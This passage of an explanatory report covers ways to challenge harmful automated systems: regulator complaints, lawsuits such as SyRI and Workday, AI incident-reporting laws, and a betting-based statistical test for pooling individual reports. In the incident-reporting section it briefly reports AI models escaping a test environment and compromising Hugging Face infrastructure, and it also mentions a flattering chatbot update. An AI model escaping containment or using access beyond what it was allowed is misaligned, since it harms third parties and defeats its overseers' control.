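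A failed petition can still have some effect. In November 2025 a Tesla owner petitioned over the manual door releases in the 2022 Model 3, which he thought people would struggle to find in an emergency. NHTSA denied the petition eight months later because the only matching complaint it found was his own. Electrek's *NHTSA denies Tesla door-release defect petition, opens new door rules* reports that the agency agreed at the same time to start writing new door-safety rules for the whole industry.

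The agency can also use ordinary complaints to investigate without a petition. In its investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, NHTSA told the company that it had received 62 complaints. Such an investigation can lead to a recall, which under this law usually means a free repair. Manufacturers must also start a recall themselves when they find a safety defect. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 of its automated driving systems because their software could drive a car into a closed freeway construction zone and keep going, according to NHTSA (2026).

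### Suing over a government system

In the Netherlands, campaigners stopped a government system called System Risk Indication (SyRI) by challenging the law that authorized it. SyRI combined data from different public bodies on matters such as taxes, benefits and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it mainly in poor neighborhoods. In March 2018, civil rights organizations and two well-known writers sued the Dutch state, and the trade union federation FNV later joined them.

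On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so nobody could check how SyRI chose people or whether it discriminated. The court held that the legislation lacked sufficient safeguards and declared it not binding. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.

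The organizations didn't have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. As in the Houston teachers' case, the government's secrecy became an argument against the system. They therefore won without seeing the risk model, but the court never found out whether SyRI was biased.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reached a more limited result on 16 February 2023. The state of Hesse let its police use software from the American company Palantir to search and link large amounts of data from different police databases, and Hamburg had passed a similar law. Journalists, lawyers and activists, supported by the civil rights organization GFF, challenged both laws as unconstitutional. They did not have to prove that the police had analyzed their data, which would have been almost impossible because the police don't tell people whose data they analyze.

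The court agreed that both laws gave the police too much freedom, because they let the police analyze data about people with no connection to a crime without requiring a specific enough danger to justify it. But the court said automated analysis could be constitutional under stricter rules. It struck down Hamburg's provision at once, and let Hesse keep using its software under tighter limits until the end of September 2023. Hesse passed a new law that summer and kept the software.

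A court can thus limit a system's use without switching it off. The German court's temporary limits reduced the harm without suddenly taking away a tool that detectives used. They also gave the legislature a deadline, because the old provision would have lapsed in October if lawmakers had not acted.

The Hesse complaint took about three and a half years, and the SyRI case nearly two. Both depended on the government needing a law to use its system. A company generally doesn't need a special law to buy a hiring tool, so a rejected applicant has to find a duty the company has breached, such as the duty not to discriminate.

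### Suing the company that made the tool

Many employers use Workday's software to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, claiming that its recommendation software disadvantaged applicants because of their race, age or disability. He could have sued the employers one by one, but each would have known only why it had rejected him, and a pattern might never have emerged.

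Workday argued that it was the wrong defendant because it wasn't the employer. SCHUFA had made a similar argument about the banks that used its scores. In July 2024 the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be liable as its customers' "agent". The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, had supported this theory. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) adds that the court partly wanted to avoid a loophole in which neither the employer nor the software vendor would be liable.

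Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that on 16 May 2025 the court allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim against Workday. Workday told the court that its system had rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. The plaintiffs' lawyers announced in Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026) that people aged 40 and over had until 7 March 2026 to join.

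This permission is provisional. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the standard at this stage is low, and that companies typically ask the court to break up the group once both sides have exchanged evidence. If Workday persuaded the court to do this, the applicants would have to continue separately, and most would probably give up.

HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday also argued that the federal law on age discrimination does not protect job applicants from practices that merely have a worse effect on older people. If the court had accepted this, the claim would have been seriously weakened, because it is very hard to prove that software rejected someone intentionally. The court refused to dismiss the claim, and the case was still pending in April, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026).

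More than three years after Mobley sued, the court had not decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and employers could keep using it. But the ruling on agents may already matter to other providers, because a company that sells software to thousands of employers can no longer assume that an American court will require every rejected applicant to sue the employer instead.

### Cost, time and power to stop a system

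The table compares the five routes. The times for petitions and lawsuits come from the cases above and are not averages.

| Route | Cost to the challenger | Time | What it can do to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act complaint | Little or nothing | No deadline for the evaluation; then at most 15 working days for the company | Correction, withdrawal or recall, if the authority decides to act |
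| GDPR complaint | Free, but suing the authority costs money | Some reply within three months; the decision can take much longer | A ban on processing the data |
| US defect petition | Free | 120 days by law; eight months to three and a half years in four cases | An investigation, which may lead to a recall |
| Lawsuit over a government system | High, so organizations usually pay | About two to three and a half years | An end to the legal basis for the system |
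| Lawsuit against a provider | Very high, though the lawyers may advance the money | More than three years without a ruling on discrimination | Damages, and possibly an order to change the system |

Lawsuits take longest, but the court must eventually rule unless the parties settle. They therefore best suit a well-funded organization that wants to establish a rule for everyone. The call-center agent, who mainly wants the software gone, should start by complaining to both authorities. She can send them much the same evidence, and if the data protection authority doesn't respond within three months, she can threaten to take it to court under Article 78.

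The GDPR also lets her sue the call center without waiting for any authority to act. National law may allow the judge to suspend the software while the case continues, if she can show that the matter is urgent. This is her best chance of stopping the software quickly if the authorities are slow, but she would have to take her own employer to court, probably with a union's help.

If she complains, she should ask her colleagues to do the same. Their complaints would make it harder for the authority to say it lacks sufficient reason to evaluate the software. The Tesla owner's petition about door releases failed partly because he was the only person who had complained.

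## Turning many individual reports into a trigger for review

A regulator that receives one complaint about an AI system can reasonably suspect bad luck or a misunderstanding. Fifty similar complaints are harder to dismiss, but somebody has to collect them, work out whether fifty is a lot, and have a duty to act if it is. Several laws and databases already collect AI incident reports, but hardly any let the affected people start a review, because they either rely on companies to report themselves or gather news stories about many different systems.

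### Incidents that companies must report

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition. It covers a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it finds a likely link between its system and the incident. There is also a final deadline, which runs from the day it learns of the incident:

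- 15 days in most cases;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" of EU laws that protect individuals.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days from the provider's report to take appropriate measures, which is much faster than any response an individual complainant can demand. But lawmakers postponed this duty along with the other high-risk rules, so it does not apply before December 2027, according to the Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

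Article 73 gives affected people no role. Someone who writes to the provider about an injury may start the 15-day reporting period by making the provider aware of it, but the provider decides whether the injury counts as a serious incident. The rule works best for obvious events, such as a death. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could also count, as a breach of fundamental rights, but someone has to compare many applicants to detect it, and the provider may never do so.

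Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's draft guidance (2025). In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI told the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

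California lets both AI developers and the public report safety incidents to the state. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the very large amount of computing power used to train them. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers and the public can use the same online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential.

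However, the office "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. A member of the public must also explain why the incident qualifies, and very few incidents do. The law covers deaths or injuries that result from losing control of a model, tampering with it or stealing it, as well as certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. Otherwise, the harm must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A lender's model that wrongly refused 10,000 people would fall far short of this threshold. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that even the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law.

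People who report the same problem in California cannot find each other either. According to CalMatters (2025), nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request, although starting in 2027 the office will publish a report about the incidents. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier model laws that include incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by the American think tank AEI.

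### Databases of news stories

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect cases from around the world. The first accepts submissions from the public, and the second gathers news headlines automatically. Dai and colleagues point out that the entries typically cover news events involving any AI system, often through misuse. For example, one entry concerns New Orleans police who used facial recognition software despite a ban. The harm came from the decision to use the software, so the entry contains little information about how well the software works.

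These collections help journalists and lawmakers see what can go wrong, but the number of entries for each type of problem mainly reflects how often newspapers wrote about it. Ten stories about ten different hiring tools are not evidence against any one of them, and no employer has to act when another story appears.

### Reports about one system

Dai, Raji and their colleagues propose a third arrangement, which they call aggregated individual reporting. It needs a particular system, the people it affects, and an administrator who runs the scheme. It also has three components:

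1. **Individual reporting.** Affected people report their own experiences with that system.
2. **Aggregation for evaluation.** The administrator combines the reports over time to find out how the system behaves.
3. **Action that depends on the result.** Certain results lead the administrator to act.

All three are necessary for a trigger. If the affected people cannot report, they depend on a company or a journalist to notice them. If nobody combines the reports, each one can look like an isolated mistake. If no result leads to action, the scheme only stores reports.

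The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards people's complaints to their bank, which must reply. Researchers have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from such patterns, and they blame the scheme's focus on resolving complaints one by one. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by two federal health agencies, is by contrast designed to detect patterns. An unusual number of side-effect reports about the same vaccine leads to an investigation, while a single report does not.

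No public scheme of this kind is in mainstream use for AI, but a few projects come close. FairFare collects data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, and its statistics have helped drivers organize and have influenced legislation. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation collected reports from YouTube users through a browser extension called RegretsReporter. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching, and that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything.

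Who runs the reporting scheme matters a great deal. OpenAI could reverse a ChatGPT update as soon as reports accumulated, as it did with GPT-4o, but it could also ignore the reports or keep the results secret. A hospital that collects doctors' reports about an AI note-taking tool cannot repair it, but can restrict its use and pressure the supplier. An outside association would be the most independent, but it would have the least information and might run out of money. A law or contract could combine these strengths by letting an association run the scheme and requiring the deployer to begin a review when reports reach a set threshold.

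### How many reports are enough

A fixed number of reports, such as 50, is a poor trigger for review. A system with a million users might receive 50 complaints in a day without being faulty, while one with 500 users might never reach 50. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system or are subject to it.

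Suppose that a consumer association collects reports from people whom a bank's lending model has refused. Applicants over 60 make up 10% of all applicants but 40% of those who report. They are overrepresented by a factor of four:

overrepresentation = share of reports ÷ share of population = 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4

With only five reports, this could easily be chance, so the association needs a statistical test. It first chooses β, the factor of overrepresentation it will tolerate. With β = 2, it tries to reject the null hypothesis that older applicants will make up no more than 2 × 10% = 20% of reports in the long run. It also chooses α, the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm, here 5%.

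The association then keeps a score for each group it wants to protect. Every score starts at zero and changes after each report:

new score = old score + ln(1 + λ × (x − β × population share))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it did not. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly each report moves the score. The association flags the group when its score reaches a fixed threshold:

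threshold = ln(number of groups ÷ α)

If the association monitors 20 groups and keeps λ at 0.4, the numbers for older applicants are:

- A report from an older applicant adds ln(1 + 0.4 × 0.8) = ln 1.32 = 0.278.
- A report from anyone else adds ln(1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = ln 0.92 = −0.083.
- Since 40% of reports come from older applicants, the average gain is 0.4 × 0.278 − 0.6 × 0.083 = 0.061 per report.
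- The threshold is ln(20 ÷ 0.05) = ln 400 = 5.99.

The score should therefore reach the threshold after about 5.99 ÷ 0.061 = 98 reports, about 39 of them from older applicants. The exact number depends on the order in which the reports arrive.

Adding more groups only slightly increases the number of reports needed. With 200 groups, the threshold would be 8.29 and the association would need about 136 reports. It could therefore monitor combinations such as women over 60 without guessing in advance whom the model harms.

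### Why the association can check after every report

With an ordinary statistical test, researchers decide in advance how much data to collect and test it once. If they instead test after every new report and stop at the first significant result, a false alarm becomes much more likely, because each test adds another chance of one. But waiting for a planned number of reports would leave people exposed to a harmful system in the meantime.

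Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets that older applicants are overrepresented in the reports. Each report from an older applicant multiplies her money by 1.32, and each other report multiplies it by 0.92. The score is the natural logarithm of her money, so the threshold of 5.99 corresponds to $400.

If older applicants make up exactly 20% of reports, the most that the null hypothesis allows, the bet is fair:

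0.2 × 1.32 + 0.8 × 0.92 = 1

On average, she neither gains nor loses. If their share is below 20%, she loses on average. Ville's inequality, a mathematical result from 1939, applies to a gambler who cannot go into debt and never has favorable odds. The probability that she will ever have 400 times her starting money is at most 1 in 400, however long she plays, so the association can check the score as often as it likes. With 20 groups, the probability of ever falsely flagging any of them is at most 20 × 1/400 = 5%.

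The gambler may change her bet after each report, as long as she sets it before seeing the next one. The full method raises λ after a report from the group and lowers it after any other report, in steps that tend to shrink as reports accumulate. In the lending example, older applicants are so overrepresented that the best bet is the maximum, λ = 1. With that bet from the start, about 59 reports would be enough.

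### From too many reports to too much harm

An alarm only proves that a group files more than its share of reports. The bank could answer that older applicants complain more readily. Dai and colleagues deal with this objection by splitting overrepresentation into two factors:

overrepresentation = relative harm × relative reporting

Relative harm is how often the group suffers the harm, and relative reporting is how many reports the group files per case of harm, both compared with the whole population.

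Suppose that the test shows an overrepresentation of at least 1.75, and that the group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per case of harm as the average. Then:

relative harm ≥ 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4

The group suffers the harm at least 40% more often than average. The bank can still dispute the figure of 1.25, but to explain away the whole result, it would have to argue that the group over-reports by more than 75%. The association should therefore first choose the tolerable level of harm and the allowance for over-reporting, then multiply them to get β.

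A second calculation estimates how much of a group has suffered the harm. Suppose that the group's unharmed members report as often as the average person in the population, and its harmed members report twice as often. The group's overrepresentation would be 1 if nobody in it had suffered harm and 2 if everyone had, so a figure of 1.5 means that half the group has suffered harm. This calculation requires the association to estimate how often people file false reports, which it cannot learn from the reports alone.

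### A test on vaccine reports

Covid-19 vaccines slightly raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. Doctors noticed individual cases in early 2021, and later studies established who was most at risk. Dai and colleagues ran their method on the VAERS reports of myocarditis in the order they arrived. They used 29 groups defined by age and sex and set a 10% limit on false alarms.

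They compared the betting test with two simpler tests that count a group's reports and flag it when the count exceeds the permitted share by a certain margin. One uses a strict margin that guarantees the limit on false alarms. The other uses a smaller margin for which the guarantee is only approximate. With β = 2, all three flagged men aged 18 to 29 first:

| Test | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
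|---|---|---|
| Counting, approximate margin | 34 reports (22 February) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| Counting, strict margin | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |

Even with β = 3, all three tests flagged the young men by 20 April. The tests flagged the boys later, partly because regulators did not authorize the vaccine for children aged 12 to 15 until May.

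These results are impressive for so few reports, but the researchers knew in hindsight to look for myocarditis. An administrator in January 2021 would have had hundreds of possible side effects to consider. The order of the reports also mattered. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the betting test flagged a group within 100 reports in only about 80 of the shuffles.

### A test on mortgage refusals

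Lending is closer to the decisions that AI systems make about people, and it was a harder case. In 2021, the news organization The Markup found racial disparities in American mortgage approvals, even between applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants at three of the largest lenders to test whether reports could have revealed such disparities. They defined harm as refusing an applicant who had a healthy level of debt for their income, and monitored 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

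No real reports existed, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting. In the first, refused applicants with healthy finances nearly always reported and those who were struggling seldom did. In the second, every refused applicant reported. The third reversed the first, so most reports came from people the lender had better reasons to refuse. The table shows the average number of reports before the betting test flagged its first group, with that group's average relative harm in brackets.

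| β | Healthy applicants report most | All refused applicants report | Struggling applicants report most |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The test correctly identified groups that suffered more of this harm, even when most reports came from struggling applicants. This is reassuring because one group in that simulation filed 2.7 times as many reports per case of harm as the average, far more than any of the chosen values of β allowed for. However, the method loses its guarantee when its assumption about reporting is wrong, and a good result on one dataset does not replace that guarantee.

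Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by a factor of 11 to 26, so an administrator should start with a low β. If the alarm goes off quickly, they can test the same reports again with a higher β to find out how serious the problem is, without invalidating the statistics.

The number of reports needed also depended on the test. With β = 1.2 and healthy applicants reporting most, the strict counting test needed 2,002 reports, about three times as many as the betting test. The approximate one needed only 85, but it tended to flag groups that had suffered somewhat less harm.

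Flagging a group also doesn't prove discrimination. The researchers measured refusals of healthy applicants as a share of all the group's applicants, so a group with unusually many healthy applicants could score high even if the lender treated everyone alike. Lenders also consider more than debt and income. An alarm is a good reason to open the lender's files, but a review would have to establish why the lender refused these people.

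### Silence among the people worst affected

The method is much better at confirming harm than at ruling it out. Suppose that a benefits system wrongly rejects recent immigrants twice as often as other people, but that they file only half as many reports per wrongful rejection, because they fear trouble with the authorities or don't know that software was involved:

overrepresentation = 2 × 0.5 = 1

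If a group's share of the reports exactly matched its share of the population, the test would almost certainly never flag that group. So a deployer must not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that its system is fair.

The administrator can reduce the number of problems that go unreported. It could put a link to the report form in every refusal letter and accept reports from relatives, doctors and advice centers. Health professionals and vaccine manufacturers must report certain events to VAERS, and a benefits agency could similarly require its caseworkers to report errors they discover. The administrator could also ask a random sample of rejected applicants what happened to them, to estimate how many people in each group had a problem and never reported it.

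### Organized false reports

In their 2026 proposal, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may try to game a reporting scheme, and mention review bombing, in which crowds flood a website with hostile reviews. A statistical test offers little protection against this, because its guarantee covers chance and not fraud. In the lending example, 22 consecutive reports from people pretending to be older applicants would set off the alarm:

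22 × 0.278 = 6.1, which is above 5.99

Someone who wanted to protect the bank could instead get people to file false reports as younger applicants. If 72 people did this while the 98 genuine reports were coming in, the score for older applicants would return to about zero.

The simplest defense is to require an application number and accept one report per decision. The bank or an independent body could confirm that the number is genuine without learning what the report contains. This would not stop real applicants from exaggerating, so a reviewer should check a random sample of reports after an alarm. The alarm should first lead to a quick investigation rather than an automatic shutdown, which could let 22 people take a useful service away from everyone else.

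### Unknown population shares

The method compares reports with the population, so the administrator must know how many people in each group the system affects. For the vaccine test, the researchers had figures by age and by sex but not for the two combined, so they estimated the share of young men by multiplying the share of young people by the share of men. An association that monitors a bank may not have any such figures.

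A wrong figure can cause a false alarm. Suppose the bank has advertised to pensioners and people over 60 now make up 25% of applicants, while the association still assumes 10%. Even if the model treats them no worse than anyone else and they report no more readily, they will file 25% of the reports. That is above the 20% limit, so the association would flag the group after roughly 870 reports.

The bank usually has the correct figures or could collect them, but it has little incentive to share them with people who may use them against it. A rule that creates a reporting scheme should therefore require the deployer to supply them regularly. If the deployer can give only a range, the association can use the group's highest plausible share, which means it would need more reports to flag the group but would avoid a false alarm.

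### Small groups

When two groups are equally overrepresented, the test tends to flag the larger one first. Suppose blind people make up 1% of the bank's applicants and 4% of reports. Like the applicants over 60, they are overrepresented by a factor of four. But with the same settings, the association would need about 1,090 reports to flag them, compared with 98 for the older applicants. At ten reports a week, flagging them would take about two years instead of ten weeks.

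The group itself would file a similar number of reports, about 43 compared with 39. The delay arises because a small group takes much longer to file that many. In the mortgage study, Dai and colleagues left out every group that made up less than 0.1% of applicants.

A scheme therefore needs another trigger for small groups. One option is to test the system directly, for example by submitting pairs of fictional applications that differ only in whether the applicant is blind. Waiting for a pattern of reports is a poor way to protect people from a system that could kill, so another option is to let a single credible report start a review if the harm is severe enough, as Article 73 does for a death.

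### Harm that falls on everyone equally

If a model wrongly refuses a fifth of all applicants regardless of age, race or sex, and all groups are equally likely to report, each group's share of the reports will match its share of the population. Thousands of people could report without setting off an alarm, because the method looks for differences between groups.

One solution is to compare the number of reports with the normal number, as VAERS does with vaccine side effects. This is difficult for a new AI system, which has no normal number yet. Reports may also jump simply because a newspaper has mentioned the scheme.

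The groups can sometimes be defined differently. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, which could reveal a manufacturing fault. Users of an AI system could similarly be grouped by software version. If a company gave an update like the flattering version of GPT-4o to 10% of its users and those users filed 40% of the reports, the figures would be the same as for the older loan applicants, and about 98 reports would be enough. The company would have to release its updates gradually, because once everyone has the new version, no comparison group remains.

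## Getting from review to correction, suspension or withdrawal

A successful appeal or an alarm from a reporting scheme shows something is probably wrong. Somebody then has to decide what to do about the system and for the people it has harmed. There are six main remedies, and an organization can combine them.

| Remedy | What the organization does | What may remain wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting one case | Changes the decision and makes up for the loss | Other people have the same problem |
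| Repairing every similar case | Searches its records for the fault and reopens those decisions | The system repeats the fault |
| Changing the system | Fixes the rule, the data or the software | Earlier wrong decisions still stand |
| Suspension | Stops using the system while somebody decides | The system returns unchanged |
| Rollback | Goes back to an earlier version or procedure | Old faults return, and recent wrong decisions still stand |
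| Abandonment | Stops using the system for good | The replacement has the same fault |

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled about a fare. The airline then updated the chatbot, but any other customers who had received the same wrong advice would still have had to complain themselves unless the airline went looking for them.

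Finding everyone affected by the same error requires good records. Suppose a benefits agency's software misread some applicants' monthly wages as weekly, which made their income look about four times as high as it was. The agency made 24,000 decisions before it noticed, and 600 of them concerned people with monthly wages. The agency can reopen just those 600 files if it kept the data behind each decision and recorded which software version made it. If it kept only the results, it may have to check all 24,000.

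### What a rollback needs

An organization can roll back its software only if it has kept the earlier version and that version can still read the current data. OpenAI met these conditions with GPT-4o, but France Télévisions said its supplier no longer supported its old chatbot. A deployer that rents software should therefore get the supplier to promise access to the previous version for a fixed period.

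The alternative is a manual procedure, which needs people who still know how to carry it out. If the benefits agency receives 200 applications a day and each takes half an hour, it needs 100 hours of work a day, or about 13 full-time caseworkers. An agency that dismissed its caseworkers when it bought the software may still have a written procedure, but it has no staff to carry it out.

In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association replaced its human helpline with a chatbot, then suspended the chatbot within weeks because it gave harmful advice, such as weight-loss tips. Pi and colleagues count this among the cases in which the organization had an easy alternative. Switching the chatbot off was easy, but it did not bring the helpline back.

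A rollback also cannot undo what people have already done on a system's advice, as in the GPT-4o case, or remove a false fraud flag that another agency has copied into its own files. The old procedure may have been unfair too. Amsterdam found bias when it tested its caseworkers, so an organization should compare the two procedures before assuming the older one is safer.

### The A-level grades of 2020

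The algorithm used to set A-level grades in August 2020 lowered nearly 40% of teachers' assessed grades and hit state schools hardest. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the system "robust" and "dependable". Students protested and threatened legal action, and within days the government dropped the algorithm and used the teachers' grades.

The government could act so fast because the teachers' grades already existed. If schools had had to assess every student from scratch, the universities would have had to wait. Teachers' assessments can be unfair too, but most students found them far more acceptable than the algorithm. However, a corrected grade did not by itself give a student back a university place that had gone to someone else.

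Stanford Health Care dropped its algorithm for distributing Covid-19 vaccines just as quickly that December. The algorithm had left frontline doctors in training out of the first round. After they protested, Stanford apologized and had people allocate the doses instead.

### What happened in 43 challenges

These two cases are among the 43 that Pi and colleagues studied. They searched the AI Incident Database for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", which produced 296 results, and added cases from two academic studies and the news. This gave them 87 candidates. They kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organization, and left out general criticism and online discussions. They stopped adding cases when further ones no longer revealed anything new.

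The study covers four kinds of challengers. Affected individuals usually complained or sued after a personal loss. Public-interest groups supported them, or acted for larger populations whose harm was harder to trace. Unions, professional bodies and employees often objected before anyone had suffered harm. Regulators are the fourth kind, and they can struggle to enforce their orders abroad.

The organizations responded in six ways:

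- **Denying responsibility.** Workday said that employers made the hiring decisions. Air Canada called its chatbot "a separate legal entity".
- **Denying or playing down the harm.** The robotaxi company Cruise at first left out of its report to California regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.
- **Restricting challenges.** Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York.
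- **Defending the system.** After a false facial recognition match led to the arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant, Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work".
- **Keeping information secret.** Idaho claimed that its formula for care budgets was a trade secret.
- **Conceding little or late.** Amazon appealed a €32 million French fine for intrusive monitoring of warehouse workers and continued the monitoring in the meantime.

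Some of these responses may be justified. Detroit's officers may have investigated badly, and a company is entitled to appeal a fine. But each response takes up the challengers' time, and they usually have less to spare than the organization does.

The researchers identified five factors that influenced the outcomes. Challengers did better when the harm was concrete and they could trace it to someone's decision, and when they formed a visible coalition. Outcomes also depended on how much the organization would lose by giving way, including whether it had an alternative, and on whether anyone could enforce a ruling against it. The fifth factor was how challengers framed the problem. Houston's teachers and the Idaho plaintiffs, for example, made progress by arguing that secrecy denied them a fair procedure, rather than by debating the formula's accuracy.

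Strength in one factor could not make up for weakness in another. Google's employees organized a large campaign against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, but the contract barred Google from withdrawing its services. The most important factor also changed over time, from evidence of harm at the start to the power to enforce after a victory.

Thirteen of the 43 disputes ended in the year they began, though in three of these the challengers got nothing or only a symbolic response. The researchers recorded abandonment in 16 cases, and compensation or the reversal of a harmful decision in seven. Only four cases had both. The overlap is small partly because some organizations abandoned a project before launch, as Apple did with a plan to scan users' photos, so there was nobody to compensate. But it also suggests that people who want compensation should demand it separately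 from the system's withdrawal.

These numbers are not success rates. The researchers relied on public sources, so they missed complaints that organizations quietly settled or ignored. One of the two academic studies they drew on was about abandoned algorithms, which probably made abandonment look more common than it is. The five factors are the researchers' explanations of past cases, and nobody has tested whether they predict the outcome of new ones.

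### Nine years after the Idaho settlement

The plaintiffs in *K.W. v. Armstrong* won but did not get the replacement budgeting tool the state had promised. Idaho's Medicaid program pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home rather than in an institution. The plaintiffs sued in 2012, after the state health department cut their payments and began setting budgets with a new tool. In March 2016 a federal court found the tool so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated due process. Under a settlement the court approved in January 2017, the department agreed to replace it.

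The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) describes what followed:

1. The two sides set a goal of finishing by 2019. The department missed it.
2. If the tool was still not ready by January 2020, the plaintiffs could ask the court to set a deadline. In December 2020, the court chose June 2022.
3. The department missed that deadline too. In November 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the two sides choose a tool and reports to the judge.
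4. In March 2025 the judge held the department in contempt and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring.

The department delayed partly because it had accepted extra federal money during the pandemic. The conditions on that money would have required it to run the old and new tools side by side, so it decided to wait until the conditions expired. The judge objected that the department had neither looked for funding to run both tools nor asked the court for more time.

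The other reason was that the publisher of the new tool refused to let the people it assessed see the user's manual. According to *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), a page of updates from the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs, the court ruled in August 2023 that keeping the manual secret would be unconstitutional. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to look for another tool. The judge did not blame the department for its original choice, because nobody had foreseen the problem, including the plaintiffs' lawyers, who had belonged to the group that compared the options. But somebody could have asked the publisher about the manual before choosing its tool.

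The department had narrowed the choice to three tools by September 2025 and expected to announce the winner by the end of the year, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!* (2025). The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026) said the department was "back to square one" and still looking for a tool.

The settlement limited the damage from the delay. Until the new tool is ready, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This kind of rollback restores earlier results, so it needs neither the old software nor the old procedure. It suits regular payments but would be useless for a job application. It also helps less if someone's needs have grown, or if they joined the program later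 and have no earlier budget.

The delay still caused harm. In 2022 Idaho's legislature raised pay rates for care providers, and some lawmakers say the raises were meant to expand services and pay for using the new tool. The Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports that the legislature has now cut $21.8 million from the raises. The owner of one care company warned that further cuts would probably force her to close.

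### Seven protected people in Arkansas

Arkansas also pays for home care for people with disabilities. Nurses decided how many hours each person received until 2016, when the state introduced an algorithm for about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018). Pi and colleagues report that nearly half of them lost a substantial number of hours. State officials called the algorithm "much more objective" than human assessors and pointed out that some people had gained hours.

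Seven people sued in January 2017, saying that the change had cut their hours by 43% on average. Within two weeks a judge ordered the state not to reassess them or reduce their hours under the new system. The state argued that they should first have used its appeals procedure, but Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) records that the state's Supreme Court rejected this and upheld the order.

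But the order covered only those seven people. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information* shows that the judge did not bar the state from using the algorithm on everyone else until 14 May 2018. A person with the same illness and the same cut could have gone without protection for 15 months because she had not joined the lawsuit.

Even the statewide ban, like the French suspensions, was based on a missed procedure and not on whether the algorithm was fair. The judge found that the state had not properly told the public what it was changing, so the state could have brought the same algorithm back after giving better notice.

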